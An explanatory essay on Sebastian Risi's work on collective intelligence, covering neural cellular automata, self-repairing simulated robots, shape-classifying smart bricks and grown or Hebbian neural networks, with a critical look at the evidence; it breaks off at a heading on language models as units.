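# Sebastian Risi on collective intelligence and decentralized control in AI systems

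## What does Risi mean by collective intelligence, and why does he think AI needs it?

Collective intelligence is the ability of a group of interacting units to solve problems that no single unit could solve alone. Ant colonies and beehives are familiar examples in nature. AI researchers use the term for systems of many simple units that exchange messages with their neighbors. The usual alternative is a monolithic network, a single neural network that is trained in one process and run as a whole. Sebastian Risi argues that AI systems would be more robust and adaptable if researchers built more of them as collectives.

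Risi is a professor at the IT University of Copenhagen and a research scientist at Sakana AI, an AI company in Tokyo. According to his university profile, he earned a diploma in computer science from Marburg in 2007 and a doctorate from the University of Central Florida in 2012. As a student he hesitated between biology and computer science, and he told Jensen (2021) in *Professorportræt* that neural networks let him combine the two.

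### Self-organization

Risi's central concept, self-organization, comes from biology. *The Future of Artificial Intelligence is Self-Organizing and Self-Assembling* (2021), an essay Risi posted on his own website, adopts a definition that Scott Camazine and colleagues published in 2001. In a self-organizing system, a global pattern emerges solely from many interactions among lower-level components, which follow their rules "using only local information, without reference to the global pattern". Building a wall is not self-organization in this sense, because the bricklayers work from a drawing and take orders from someone who has seen it.

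Risi's first examples are social insects. Ants link their bodies into bridges and rafts, and termites build nests several meters high with no external plan. His example within a single organism is the embryo, which starts as one egg cell and forms tissues through interactions between neighboring cells. Genes control the sequence of events that produces the animal, rather than storing a picture of its finished form. Some animals can repeat part of this process after an injury, as a salamander does when it regrows its tail. Camazine and colleagues point out that this repair needs no extra machinery, since the process that made the pattern can also restore it.

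Risi doesn't formally define collective intelligence in the essay, but he recommends a survey that does, Ha and Tang's *Collective Intelligence for Deep Learning* (2021). They define the field as the study of group intelligence that emerges from interactions between many individuals, whether they cooperate or compete. They use "emergence" to mean that the group has properties its members lack on their own. Risi's usage fits this definition, but he puts more emphasis on decentralized control, in which each unit acts on its own state and its neighbors' messages and no unit directs the rest.

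### The neural cellular automaton

Engineers can write the local rules by hand. In 2014, Michael Rubenstein and colleagues had a thousand small robots, called kilobots, assemble into given shapes through local communication. People had designed the algorithms each robot used to work out its position and find its place. Risi wanted to know whether a machine could learn such rules instead. The model he uses most for this is the neural cellular automaton (NCA).

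An ordinary cellular automaton is a grid of cells. Each cell has a state, and at every time step a fixed rule computes its next state from its current state and those of its neighbors. In the best-known example, John Conway's Game of Life from 1970, a cell is either alive or dead. A living cell with fewer than two living neighbors dies, and a dead cell with exactly three comes alive. A programmer can store such a rule as a table with one entry for every possible neighborhood. A cell and its eight neighbors, with two states each, need 2⁹ = 512 entries. With ten states the table would need a billion entries, and with continuous values no table could list every neighborhood.

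In an NCA, a small neural network replaces the table, and every cell runs a copy of the same network. A cell's state is a list of numbers, and *Growing Neural Cellular Automata*, the 2020 paper that made the method popular, uses sixteen. Three give the cell's color, and one gives its opacity, which marks whether the cell counts as living. The other twelve are hidden channels, which have no assigned meaning and serve as memory and as messages to neighbors. Alexander Mordvintsev, the paper's first author, told Quanta Magazine (2025) that without hidden variables "it just doesn't work".

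One update runs as follows. The cell collects its own sixteen numbers, plus sixteen that measure how each value changes from left to right across the neighborhood and sixteen that measure the change from top to bottom. The network takes these 48 numbers, passes them through a layer of 128 artificial neurons and outputs sixteen changes, one for each number in the state. A random draw then determines whether the cell applies the changes or skips this step:

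new state = old state + *m* × *f*(own state, neighbors' states)

Here *f* is the shared network and *m* is the random mask, which is 1 or 0 with equal probability. If a hidden channel is at 0.2 and the network outputs +0.3, the channel moves to 0.5 when *m* is 1 and stays at 0.2 when *m* is 0. Because of the mask, the cells don't update in step with a common clock. Mordvintsev introduced it because the patterns looked unnatural to him when all the cells updated together.

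Two consequences of this design matter for Risi's argument. First, the rule is very small. It has 48 × 128 weights into the middle layer and 128 × 16 out of it, for a total of 8,192, which agrees with the roughly 8,000 parameters Quanta Magazine reports. A grid of a million cells needs no more weights than a grid of a hundred. Second, information travels slowly, because a signal can cross at most one cell per step. A cell twenty squares from an injury cannot respond to it for at least twenty steps, and any agreement across the whole grid takes many rounds of messages.

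Cells can also reach such agreement on which digit they form together, as well as on their own color. In *Self-classifying MNIST Digits*, Randazzo and colleagues (2020) placed one cell on each pixel of a handwritten numeral. Each cell had ten output channels, one for each possible digit, and nine general-purpose channels for communication. No cell received the whole image, but the cells usually converged on a shared answer. Ha and Tang note that cells in different parts of a numeral sometimes disagreed.

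For a long time, the obstacle was finding a rule that produces a desired pattern. In 2017, Risi, Stefano Nichele and others used evolutionary search, which varies a population of candidate solutions and keeps the better ones. It found networks that grew simple patterns from a single cell, but it struggled even with a Nordic flag. Risi suspects that the search got stuck on solutions that no small variation could improve.

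In *Growing Neural Cellular Automata*, Mordvintsev, Randazzo and colleagues (2020) showed that gradient descent, the standard training method for neural networks, does much better when the target is known. The procedure starts with one living cell, runs the automaton for a number of steps and compares the result with the target picture. It then calculates how each weight contributed to the error and adjusts all the weights slightly. After many repetitions, the cells can grow the target picture and, with suitable training, regrow it after damage.

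### The argument of the 2021 essay

Risi begins the essay's argument with two observations about natural collectives. They have no central controller, so their members can react to a change on the spot. They also have redundancy, meaning more units than the task needs. He infers that such systems can keep working when individuals fail or conditions change.

Redundancy makes a system resilient when its units fail separately, but it helps less when they share a defect. The cells of an NCA share everything except their states, so if their common network responds badly to some configuration, every cell that meets that configuration will too. Growth from a seed also passes through a single-cell stage, when there is no redundancy. Risi now leads a project on chips for spacecraft whose circuits are meant to recover from radiation damage by local message-passing. The project's entry in CORDIS, the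 European Union's research database, presents this as an alternative to "costly redundancy". Spare parts and self-repair are different sources of resilience, which the 2021 argument does not distinguish.

Risi then contrasts natural collectives with human engineering, in which an architect draws a plan, a chain of command carries it out, and the finished building cannot repair itself. He sees artificial neural networks as similarly engineered, since people usually design the architecture and an external algorithm tunes the weights, whereas biological nervous systems grow. He grants that artificial networks have performed amazingly well, citing grandmaster-level play in the video game StarCraft and the prediction of protein structures, but he holds that they often generalize poorly to situations absent from their training.

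Ha and Tang extend this contrast, tracing many of deep learning's weaknesses to building networks the way engineers build bridges, to withstand their surroundings rather than adapt to them. They compare a Roman bridge in Spain with one that army ants form from their own bodies. They also suggest that the field's direction may be an accident of history. In 1988 Leon Chua and Lin Yang introduced cellular neural networks, analog circuits in which each unit interacts only with its immediate neighbors. Thousands of papers followed, and at least two companies formed to build the hardware, but after about 2006 the subject almost vanished from AI research.

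The decline looks less accidental in their own account. Setting up one of these circuits meant solving at least nine differential equations, and practitioners often copied known solutions from a cookbook and adjusted them by hand. Deep learning offered software that anyone with basic programming skills could use. Ease of training is an advantage of monolithic networks, and Risi concedes in the essay that self-organizing systems are harder to train and control.

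Neural cellular automata (NCAs) are themselves partly grown and partly engineered. Mordvintsev and colleagues trained their cells with an external, human-designed algorithm that compared the entire picture with the entire target. Control is decentralized while the pattern grows, but the training was as centralized as that of any image classifier. If NCAs are more robust than monolithic networks, the reason must be how they run, because both learn in the same way.

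Risi concludes that self-organization "likely is a key ingredient" of the robustness of living things, and that AI might gain by borrowing it. He adds that it is not the only ingredient, and that training in varied environments also seems important. This qualification matters because the argument is an analogy, and animals differ from artificial networks in other ways that could explain more of their resilience than self-organization does. They have bodies, they keep learning throughout their lives, and natural selection has tested their ancestors in many environments.

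The three training regimes in the 2020 paper suggest, on a small scale, how much of the capacity for repair comes from collective organization and how much from varied training. When Mordvintsev and colleagues trained cells only to grow a pattern, some patterns exploded or decayed after growth ended, while others stayed nearly stable or even regrew missing parts. Cells trained to hold the pattern for longer often developed some ability to regenerate. Cells damaged during training regenerated much better, especially at the center of the pattern. Some capacity for repair therefore emerged without training for it, as Risi's account would predict, but reliable repair came from exposure to damage, which is a form of varied training.

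The essay also discusses compression. A genome holds far too little information to specify every connection in a complex brain, so it has to encode a smaller set of rules for growing the brain and changing its connections. The neuroscientist Anthony Zador named this limit the genomic bottleneck in 2019. Risi draws on a suggestion from neuroscience that the limit helps animals generalize, since a short list of rules cannot include a separate response to every circumstance. This is a reason to favor compact, shared rules, which NCAs have, but not in itself a reason to do without a central controller, since a compact rule could just as well grow a brain that has one.

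### How well the charge of brittleness has aged

Risi cites four experiments, published between 2015 and 2020, to support his claim that artificial networks are brittle. Two fooled image classifiers, in one case by changing a single pixel. In 2019 Adam Gleave and colleagues tested trained agents against opponents with unfamiliar strategies in a simulated soccer game. An opponent could make an agent's play collapse just by throwing itself to the ground. In 2020 Xinghua Qu and colleagues added a few pixels to the screen of the video game Breakout, which was enough to defeat an agent trained to play it.

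In all these experiments, the researchers searched for inputs that would make the network fail. They proved that such inputs exist, which is serious wherever someone has a motive to find them, but they did not measure how often a network fails when its surroundings change in ordinary ways. Ha and Tang give examples closer to ordinary change, including image classifiers that miss rotated objects unless their training prepared them for it, and models that stop working properly when their inputs arrive in a different number or order. In his 2021 interview with Jensen, Risi gave the example of a self-driving car that mistook a truck's trailer for open road.

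In the same interview he said that AI remained confined to narrow fields and well-defined tasks, which is no longer true. A single large language model now writes software, answers expert questions in many disciplines and carries out long tasks as an agent. Developers achieved this mainly with larger networks and much broader training, and without decentralized control. Since 2021, varied training, which Risi had mentioned in passing, has done more to make AI general than the self-organization he was arguing for.

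A model can handle nearly everything its users ask and still fail on an input that an attacker has searched for, so broad ability does not rule out the fragility found in experiments on image classifiers and game players. But those experiments all used much smaller, more specialized networks, so they do not establish how fragile a present-day language model is.

### Risi's position since 2021

Risi has adjusted his view of large models but still argues for collective intelligence. In December 2022, the European Research Council awarded him 1.9 million euros for GROW-AI, a project to develop networks that grow from compact programs, much as a genome directs the growth of a nervous system. In *ITU researcher secures ERC Consolidator grant to develop rapid learning abilities*, he told Jensen (2022) that scaling had produced "truly ground-breaking results", but he doubted it would lead to more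 general AI by itself. He also discussed the essay's ideas with Yannic Kilcher in a video interview, *The Future of AI Is Self-Organizing and Self-Assembling*, which covered swarms, neural cellular automata and how local computation compares with centralized computation.

In November 2025 Risi and three co-authors published a free online edition of *Neuroevolution*, a textbook on evolving neural networks. The co-authors are Yujin Tang and David Ha, who wrote the 2021 survey and now both work at Sakana AI, and Risto Miikkulainen of the University of Texas at Austin. A course draft of the seventh chapter, *Neuroevolution of Collective Systems*, repeats the essay's passage on redundancy and the absence of central control almost word for word, and adds that collective systems "lack a single point of failure". According to the draft, methods for growing neural networks by self-organization cannot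 yet compete with the state of the art.

Risi made the same point when discussing a set of physical bricks that collectively identify the shape they form. He told Scientific American, in *These smart bricks know what object they make up*, that a future of machines that build themselves is about "local self-organization where you don't have one failure point".

When the textbook came out, Risi called large language models "incredibly powerful" in an interview for the IT University of Copenhagen's *Can natures own design process help the next big AI leap*. He said he and his co-authors hoped to combine them with evolutionary principles. This is a milder proposal than replacing monolithic networks with collectives, and it concerns how researchers search for good systems more than how the finished systems run. He also complained that a "monoculture" of language models dominates AI research, and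 said he wanted the next generation of researchers to try other approaches.

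## Can identical units build, recognize and repair a body using only local messages?

The neural cellular automata (NCAs) of 2020 grew flat pictures. Risi and his collaborators have since applied the method to solid bodies, first in simulation and later in physical bricks. Simulated cells can grow a body from a single seed and regrow parts that researchers cut away. The physical bricks can recognize the shape they form, but they cannot move, so people still build and repair it.

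### Minecraft structures

Sudhakaran, Grbic and colleagues (2021), in *Growing 3D Artefacts and Functional Machines with Neural Cellular Automata*, grew houses, trees and machines in Minecraft, a video game with a world made of cubic blocks. Each cell's state held a block type, whether the cell was alive, and ten or twelve hidden channels. Training followed the procedure for flat pictures, with runs of about fifty or sixty steps. The third dimension added a problem, because most of the space around a building is air and the networks tended to predict air too often. To correct this, the researchers scored air and solid blocks separately and added a penalty when the overall outline was wrong.

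The largest structure, a cathedral, had 3,584 blocks, and an apartment building combined 50 types of block. The cathedral came out with many stray blocks, but most of the others closely resembled their targets. A jungle temple contained a working arrow trap, although the training rewarded only resemblance.

The repair test used a caterpillar, a 137-block machine that crawls using pistons. When the researchers cut it in half, a network trained with damage regrew 99% of the blocks, while one trained without it regrew 30%. Each structure needed its own network, trained from scratch. Risi points out in *The Future of Artificial Intelligence is Self-Organizing and Self-Assembling* that gradient descent can train cells to grow a given structure, but the cells do not discover new ones.

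### Robots that grow and walk

Horibe, Walker and Risi (2021), in *Regenerating Soft Robots through Neural Cellular Automata*, replaced the target shape with the goal of traveling as far as possible. Their simulated robots were made of small cubes called voxels, within a space of 7 × 7 × 7 cells. As a robot grew, the shared network gave each voxel one of four materials. Two were muscles that expanded and contracted in opposite phase, and two were passive, one stiff like bone and the other softer. Evolutionary search kept the networks whose robots traveled farthest, after subtracting a penalty for each voxel. Early trials without the penalty produced only boxes, but with it the search found robots that jumped, crawled, slid or pulled themselves along.

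The robots used local control only to grow. Once a robot was complete, a single oscillating signal drove all its muscles, so its walking depended on a central clock.

To test repair, the researchers removed the left side of three robots and ran the growth networks again, but the bodies did not recover. They then evolved a second network for each robot, only for repair, and scored it on how many voxels matched the original body. This worked better, but the repaired tripod traveled only 45% as far as the original, even though the two bodies matched in 728 of 729 cells. The one missing voxel had apparently kept it from spinning.

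A robot with many legs matched its original body in 667 of 729 cells, or 91%, and recovered 22% of its movement. The 91% overstates the accuracy of the repair because it counts the 386 cells in the outermost layer of the grid, which are always empty. All 62 errors were in the other 343 cells, an error rate of 18%. The two-legged robot recovered the most movement, reaching 86%, but its undamaged half could already manage 67% alone.

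Horibe and colleagues suspected that their simple evolutionary search had got stuck, which would explain why they needed two networks. In a 2022 follow-up, they used evolution only to design the robots, then used gradient descent to train one network per robot to both grow the body and repair it. During training, they removed spherical chunks of the body. This time they tested cuts from six sides, each removing three of the body's seven layers. The tripod recovered all its movement every time, and the two-legged robot recovered at least 93%.

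The many-legged robot recovered at least 83% after four of the cuts, but only 43% and 25% after the other two. Its body matched the original by 97.9% both when it recovered 83% and when it recovered 25%, so the location of the errors evidently mattered more than their number. *Neuroevolution of Collective Systems* recommends this approach more generally, using evolution to find designs and gradient descent to reproduce them. This approach does mean that the repair network trains against a complete picture of the body, as in Minecraft.

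### Bricks that recognize their shape

Engineers have tried for almost three decades to make robots that assemble themselves from modules. Moreno, Faina and colleagues (2025), in *Smart Cellular Bricks for Decentralized Shape Classification and Damage Recovery*, argue that one thing still missing is a way for the modules to infer what shape they form. Walker, Palm and colleagues (2022), in *Physical Neural Cellular Automata for 2D Shape Classification*, had already built flat modules for this purpose, with Risi as a co-author. The 2025 project extends the idea to three dimensions and almost 200 physical units. *Nature Communications* published the final version of the paper in July 2026, and Sakana AI's *Smart Cellular Bricks* describes the project as a collaboration between the IT University of Copenhagen, Sakana AI and the software company Autodesk.

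Each brick is a cube a few centimeters across, made of six circuit boards with an electrical connector on every face. The connectors hold the bricks together and carry power and messages. A microcontroller inside runs the neural network, and a colored light shows the brick's current answer. The seven possible answers are plane, chair, car, table, house, guitar and boat.

A brick's state consists of 28 numbers. One marks the brick as living, twenty are hidden channels, and seven are scores for the possible answers. The network takes in the brick's own state and those of up to six neighbors, or 7 × 28 = 196 numbers. It outputs changes to every number except the living marker. The layer sizes imply about 26,000 weights, which are the same in every brick.

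The bricks alternate between running the network and exchanging states with their neighbors. Each brick sends its state five times within a window of up to three seconds, and the receiver discards any message that arrives incomplete. The network receives zeros for a face if no valid message comes through it or if nothing is attached to it, so a brick cannot directly distinguish a silent neighbor from empty space.

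All the bricks run the same program, so at first they differ only in which of their faces have neighbors. For instance, a brick at the bottom of a table leg has one neighbor, while a brick in the middle of a one-layer tabletop has four. As in any NCA, this information travels one brick farther with each exchange.

The researchers trained the network in simulation on 487 shapes of 16 to 562 cubes. They took these from ShapeNet, a collection of digital 3D models, reduced them to a grid of at most 15 × 15 × 15, and removed by hand any that had fallen apart or become unrecognizable. The simulated cubes exchanged messages for 60 to 120 steps, after which gradient descent adjusted the network to bring each cube's answer closer to the correct label for the whole shape.

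In simulation, the cubes gave the correct answer 98.97% of the time, averaged over all 487 shapes. Moreno and colleagues had used the same shapes for training, so this is not an estimate of performance on new objects. The cubes did worst on houses, at about 85%, but only six of the shapes are houses, so they barely affect the average. If every class counted equally, the average would be 97.0%. The table gives the preprint's figures for each class, including the regrowth results discussed below.

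| Class | Training shapes | Correct answers | Regrowth accuracy, 20 hidden channels | Regrowth accuracy, 128 hidden channels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Table | 125 | 99.66% | 57% | 92% |
| Boat | 114 | 99.27% | 68% | 95% |
| Plane | 103 | 99.54% | 48% | 91% |
| Guitar | 68 | 96.98% | 23% | 67% |
| Chair | 61 | 99.71% | 53% | 93% |
| Car | 10 | 98.6% | 63% | 93% |
| House | 6 | 85.04% | 21% | 64% |

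The team then loaded the trained network onto physical bricks without further training. They built a plane, a boat, a guitar of 26 bricks and a round table of 197, and tested each three times. In all twelve runs, every brick ended up identifying the object correctly. Each run lasted 60 cycles, about three minutes, but the bricks had agreed by the 23rd, after about 70 seconds. Sabine Hauert, who studies swarm robotics at the University of Bristol and did not take part in the work, told Scientific American that it was "remarkable that the bricks can infer the global shape" from local information alone.

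There is less evidence on unfamiliar shapes. The researchers tested four: a table with five short legs in random positions, a boat with its bridge off center, a smaller plane and a smaller table. The bricks classified the first three correctly but misclassified the small table as a chair. Sakana AI suggests that the smaller version had too few modules to preserve the features that distinguish a table.

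The hidden channels offer some clues to how the network separates these two classes. In tables, their values soon form gradients from left to right and from the center outward, much as chemical gradients mark out positions in an embryo. In one chair, the cubes of the seat and backrest first classified the object as a table. A front-to-back gradient then developed, and the "chair" classification spread forward from the backrest. The researchers propose that "table" is the default for both classes until a signal from a backrest overrides it. That default would not easily explain why the bricks misclassified the small table as a chair, since it had no backrest.

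### Why the guitar fails and the plane does not

To test robustness, the researchers disabled 5, 10 or 15% of the physical bricks at random, so they could neither send nor receive messages. They ran each condition five times per shape. Most shapes remained highly recognizable at 5%, and the plane and boat did almost as well at 15%. The guitar was much more fragile, because a single disabled brick in its neck can cut the body off from the head, so that each part has to identify the shape without information from the other.

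A simplified example, not taken from the experiment, gives a sense of the difference. Suppose the neck is a single row of five bricks and each brick fails independently. The neck carries messages only if all five work:

- at 5% failures, 0.95⁵ = 77%
- at 15% failures, 0.85⁵ = 44%

Now suppose the guitar has two separate rows of five, either of which can carry the messages. The connection fails only if both rows do:

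- at 5% failures, 1 − (1 − 0.77)² = 95%
- at 15% failures, 1 − (1 − 0.44)² = 69%

Adding five more bricks to the guitar's body would not change the first pair of figures. Extra bricks protect communication only where they open another path, as they do in the plane, where messages can usually go around a silent brick. Whether a machine can avoid having "one failure point", as Risi hopes, therefore depends on its shape as well as on how it is controlled.

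The test was also less severe than some real failures would be. The researchers silenced the bricks through a software setting, so the bricks' wiring still passed electricity to their neighbors. An external supply powers the whole structure through one or two bricks, so if a brick in the neck broke off completely, the bricks beyond it could lose power as well as messages.

### Detecting damage and regrowing

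In another experiment, each cell had to detect whether a neighbor was missing and, if so, in which of the six directions. The researchers trained the network on shapes with spheres and cubes cut out of them. According to Sakana AI, one network in the journal version learned this task together with shape recognition. It detected damage with 94.8% average accuracy and still classified shapes with 98.9% accuracy.

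The same signals can guide regrowth. Starting from a small cluster of simulated cells, the researchers kept adding new cells wherever existing ones signaled a gap, until none did. The network had never trained on such small fragments, yet it rebuilt most shapes well.

Regrowth accuracy depended heavily on the number of hidden channels. In the preprint, it was above 90% for five of the seven classes with 128 channels, but ranged from 21% to 68% with 20, the number in the physical bricks' shape-recognition network. Bricks with 128 channels would have to send messages about five times as long, over links that already need repeated transmission. Guitars and houses were the hardest to regrow at every number of channels tested. Houses may have been hard because the training set had few of them, but it had more guitars than chairs, which were easier to regrow.

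The journal version also extends the simulations to grids of 64 × 64 × 64 and to objects of more than 18,000 cubes, including some hollow objects. Sakana AI reports that larger and more complex objects needed larger networks, but that the increase was predictable. Time would also be a constraint in hardware. At three seconds per cycle, a signal would take more than three minutes to cross a straight row of 64 bricks, longer than an entire recognition run takes now.

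### What stayed central

No unit directs the others once the bricks are running, but much of what makes this possible comes from outside the collective. A central training process set the network's weights using a label for each complete shape, and the researchers copied the same program to every brick over Wi-Fi. The network has different weights for each direction, so the bricks must share an orientation. They start together when someone turns on the power and stop after a fixed number of cycles, rather than when they detect that they agree.

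The damage task in the preprint relied on even more central information. A damaged table can look just like an intact chair, so a cell cannot identify a gap without knowing what the object should be. Moreno and colleagues therefore gave the cells a compressed encoding of the complete target shape. The cells still exchanged only local messages, but they also had a version of the global pattern, which Risi's definition of self-organization excludes. The regrowth results are evidence that cells can carry out a shared plan using local messages, but not that they can repair a body without one.

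The researchers also checked their wiring with a conventional central method. Each brick sent its identification number to its neighbors, and a computer collected the results, reconstructed the shape and listed any missing connections. For a small structure that can communicate with a computer, this already does much of the job of damage detection. The local method is more useful when no such computer is available or when the structure has to respond by itself.

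Risi's examples of near-term uses are toys. He told Scientific American that children might build a dinosaur that then roars, or use construction bricks that indicate where the next one goes. Both suit the present technology, because the child moves the bricks and the manufacturer can supply the plan. Sakana AI's longer-term examples are buildings that report their own damage and structures that repair themselves. For self-repair, the company says, the bricks will need a way to move, smaller electronics, better connectors, and the ability to recruit spare bricks from a shared pool.

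## Can the same principle organize a neural network or a group of language models?

Risi and his collaborators have also applied local rules inside neural networks, first to the connections and later to the neurons. In simulation, these networks can drive, walk and balance a pole, and some recover from damage when an ordinary network does not. All are tiny by current standards, and an outer search or training loop scored each network's behavior as a whole. Risi has also co-written a study of groups of language models, and other researchers have found that such groups can develop biases that the individual models don't have.

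### Connections with their own learning rules

In an ordinary network, training sets the weight of each connection, and the weights then stay fixed. Najarro and Risi (2020), in *Meta-Learning through Hebbian Plasticity in Random Networks*, searched for learning rules instead of weights. Their networks started with random weights. At every time step, each connection then adjusted its weight by a Hebbian rule, a local rule that depends on the activity of the two neurons the connection joins:

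weight change = η × (A·x·y + B·x + C·y + D)

Here *x* is the activity of the sending neuron and *y* that of the receiving neuron. A sets the response to their joint activity, B and C set the response to each neuron alone, D pushes the weight steadily up or down, and η is the learning rate. Evolutionary search chose these five numbers separately for each connection. Suppose that for one connection η = 0.1, A = 0.5, B = −0.2, C = 0.1 and D = 0.05, and that *x* = 0.8 and *y* = 0.5. The change is then

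0.1 × (0.20 − 0.16 + 0.05 + 0.05) = 0.014

and a weight of 0.030 becomes 0.044. At the next step the neurons' activities will differ, and so will the change.

The network receives no reward signal during its life, so its weights change only in response to activity. Only the evolutionary search uses reward, scoring each set of coefficients by how well the whole agent performs over an episode.

The first test was a racing game on randomly generated tracks. The best Hebbian network averaged 872 points over 100 runs, compared with 711 for a fixed-weight network optimized by the same search. A standard reinforcement learning method, PPO, had scored 865, and the best method at the time 914. Only part of the Hebbian network was plastic, as the 1,362 weights that processed the image stayed fixed.

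In the second test, a simulated four-legged robot had to walk as far as possible. The search used two versions of the robot, one undamaged and one with a damaged right front leg. Najarro and Risi then tested the best networks on a version the search had never used, with a damaged left front leg.

| Body | Used in the search? | Distance, Hebbian network | Distance, fixed weights |
|---|---|---|---|
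| Undamaged | Yes | 1,051 | 1,604 |
| Damaged right front leg | Yes | 1,019 | 1,431 |
| Damaged left front leg | No | 452 | 68 |

The Hebbian network could still walk with the unfamiliar injury, while the fixed network fell short of the 100 units that counted as success. But the fixed network walked 53% farther on the undamaged body and 40% farther on the familiar damaged one. Results on the unfamiliar body varied widely, and the table shows the best networks from a single evolutionary run. Najarro and Risi suspected that reliable generalization would require training on many different bodies.

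The comparison also favored the Hebbian network because the fixed network had no memory. The fixed network always responded to the same sensor readings with the same action, so it could not gather evidence about its body over time. A recurrent network can gather such evidence with fixed weights, because its activity carries information from one step to the next. The experiment therefore shows that some form of memory helps, but not that the memory has to consist of local weight changes.

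Self-repair is a more distinctive result, because an ordinary network has no mechanism for it. The random weights needed only 30 to 80 time steps to become useful. When Najarro and Risi set a third of the weights to zero mid-walk, the robot faltered briefly, and the rules restored a working set of weights within a few steps. The researchers noted that robots able to work while damaged could help in industry and elderly care, but could also be easier to put to military use.

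### Fewer rules for the same network

The search had to set five coefficients for each of the walking network's 12,288 connection weights, or 61,440 numbers in total. Under a genomic bottleneck, a few rules would instead govern many connections. In *Testing the Genomic Bottleneck Hypothesis in Hebbian Meta-Learning*, Palm, Najarro and Risi (2020) tried to use the search to find a small set of rules and assign each connection to one of them at the same time. The resulting agents performed poorly, and the researchers concluded that solving both problems at once is difficult.

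Pedersen and Risi (2021) had more success in *Evolving and Merging Hebbian Learning Rules* by starting with one rule per connection and gradually merging them. At intervals during the search, a clustering algorithm grouped rules with similar coefficients and replaced each group with a single rule. By the end, 384 rules remained, each shared by 32 connections on average, and the number of trainable parameters had fallen from 61,440 to 1,920.

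Pedersen and Risi optimized the agents on the standard robot and tested them on 30 slightly altered bodies. Merging the rules removed 97% of the parameters without loss, and the merged rules were somewhat more robust than the unmerged ones. However, training fixed-weight networks with noise was simpler and made them equally robust.

The gain may arise because a rule that serves a single connection can adapt to a quirk of the training robot, such as the exact length of one leg. A rule shared by dozens of connections across the network has to work under more varied conditions, which makes such quirks harder to exploit. Sharing also makes the network more like an NCA, which uses one rule for all cells.

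### Growing a network from one neuron

Najarro, Sudhakaran and Risi (2023), in *Towards Self-Assembling Artificial Neural Networks through Neural Developmental Programs*, took sharing to its limit. A neural developmental program is a small program that runs as an identical copy in every neuron and directs the growth of the network. It consists of three small neural networks:

- The state network updates a neuron's state, a list of numbers, using messages from the neurons connected to it.
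- The replication network reads that state and decides whether the neuron divides.
- The weight network takes the states of two neurons and sets the strength of the connection between them.

Growth usually starts from a single neuron. In each cycle, the neurons exchange messages for enough rounds that information can cross the whole network. Some neurons then divide, and each new neuron connects to its parent and its parent's neighbors. When growth ends, the researchers designate some neurons as inputs and others as outputs, and the finished network performs the task without changing further.

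The researchers trained some programs by evolutionary search and others by gradient descent. With gradient descent, growth began with a minimal network connecting the inputs to the outputs. The tasks included balancing a pole on a cart, landing a simulated spacecraft (Lunar Lander), reading handwritten digits reduced to 8 × 8 pixels, and controlling a running robot (HalfCheetah) by imitating recorded examples.

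| Task | Training | Parameters in the program | Size of the grown network | Score | Point of comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pole balancing | Evolution | 162 | 10 neurons | 500 | 500 counts as solved |
| Lunar Lander | Evolution | 868 | 16 neurons | 116 | 200 counts as solved |
| Digits | Gradient descent | 13,739 | 98 neurons | 93% | None given |
| HalfCheetah | Gradient descent | 11,889 | 56 neurons | 29 | 43.1 for ordinary imitation learning |

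Only HalfCheetah, among these tasks, has a score from an ordinary network for comparison, and the grown network reached about two-thirds of that score. The Lunar Lander score is an average over landings whose scores varied widely, with a standard deviation of 124.

The programs did not achieve the compression that motivates the approach either. The Lunar Lander program used 868 parameters to produce a network with 78 connections. Najarro and colleagues point out that longer growth could produce a network larger than its program, but more growth did not always improve performance. With gradient descent, the Lunar Lander score peaked at 130 with 37 neurons and fell to 110 with 77. The programs also had no mechanism for stopping growth, so the researchers set the number of growth steps.

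### Keeping the neurons different

When Nisioti, Plantec and colleagues, including Risi, grew networks for harder tasks, they found that the neurons' states tended to converge early in growth (*Growing Artificial Neural Networks for Control*, 2024). Because the neurons all run the same program, those in the same state make the same decisions, and the network becomes too uniform to produce complex behavior.

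They tried two remedies. The first gives each starting neuron a permanent label that its descendants inherit, so the network develops distinct lineages. The second, borrowed from biology, is lateral inhibition, in which a neuron that divides or changes blocks its neighbors from doing the same for two steps. Inhibition preserved some diversity even without labels, but networks without labels did not improve on any task. With labels, the programs grew networks of up to 100 neurons that solved four simulated robot tasks, including walking on four legs. The designers assign the labels before growth begins, so the variety they provide does not emerge from local interactions.

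Nisioti and colleagues also tested whether growth itself was useful. They compared the grown networks with a one-step method that gave every neuron a unique label and calculated each weight from the labels of the two neurons it joined. This method is as compact as a developmental program, but it involves no growth or messages. The two performed about equally well on all four tasks, and evolving the weights directly produced fast running sooner on two of them. The researchers report no benefit from growth over time, though they expect one on larger tasks. With three training runs per method, the experiment could have missed a small difference.

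Growth has a clearer purpose when it continues during the agent's life. In *Evolving Self-Assembling Neural Networks* (2024), Plantec, Pedersen, Risi and colleagues built networks of 32 or 64 neurons that add and remove connections while performing a task. One task was a foraging game on a row of five squares, with food at one end that sometimes moved to the other. Most of the evolved networks learned to return to where they had last found food and to try the other end if the food was gone. Networks that stopped changing after the growth phase could not adapt when the food moved.

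In pole balancing, networks that could change their connections found good solutions, while those that could only adjust existing weights failed. Some networks went through 100 steps of random, internally generated activity before the task began, and these could often balance the pole from the first attempt. The networks solved the most difficult task, swinging up a pendulum and holding it upright, in only a few runs. Plantec and colleagues acknowledge that their method still performs worse than the usual reinforcement learning architectures.

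Although no unit directs the others, these networks are also less local than the earlier Hebbian ones. Every connection receives the latest reward, a global signal, and a neuron's update can depend on neurons it isn't connected to.

Researchers outside Risi's group have continued this work. *Activity-Dependent Plasticity in Morphogenetically-Grown Recurrent Networks* (2026) examined 50,000 grown networks and found that the effect of plasticity depended mainly on how it interacted with a network's structure, not on the plasticity settings alone. If so, a learning rule that works well in one network may not work well in another.

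Fehrman, Morra and Naumann, neuroscientists at Duke University, point out in *Learning Time-Varying Connectomes for Stable Behavior Across Development* (2026) that researchers score neural developmental programs only after growth has finished, whereas an animal has to survive while its brain is still developing. They evolved controllers for two simulated behaviors, following moving stripes and approaching a light. Controllers optimized at a single stage of growth generally failed at other stages. Optimizing at three stages was often enough to keep performance high throughout growth, including at stages the search had not used.

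However, their networks did not organize themselves. A single compact function calculated each connection from the positions of the two neurons and the network's age, and the researchers set when and where new neurons appeared. Risi and Kenneth Stanley had used a similar function years earlier to produce controllers for robots with different leg lengths. Like the one-step method that Nisioti and colleagues tested, this approach has the benefits of a compact rule but does not use local growth.

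### Language models as the units

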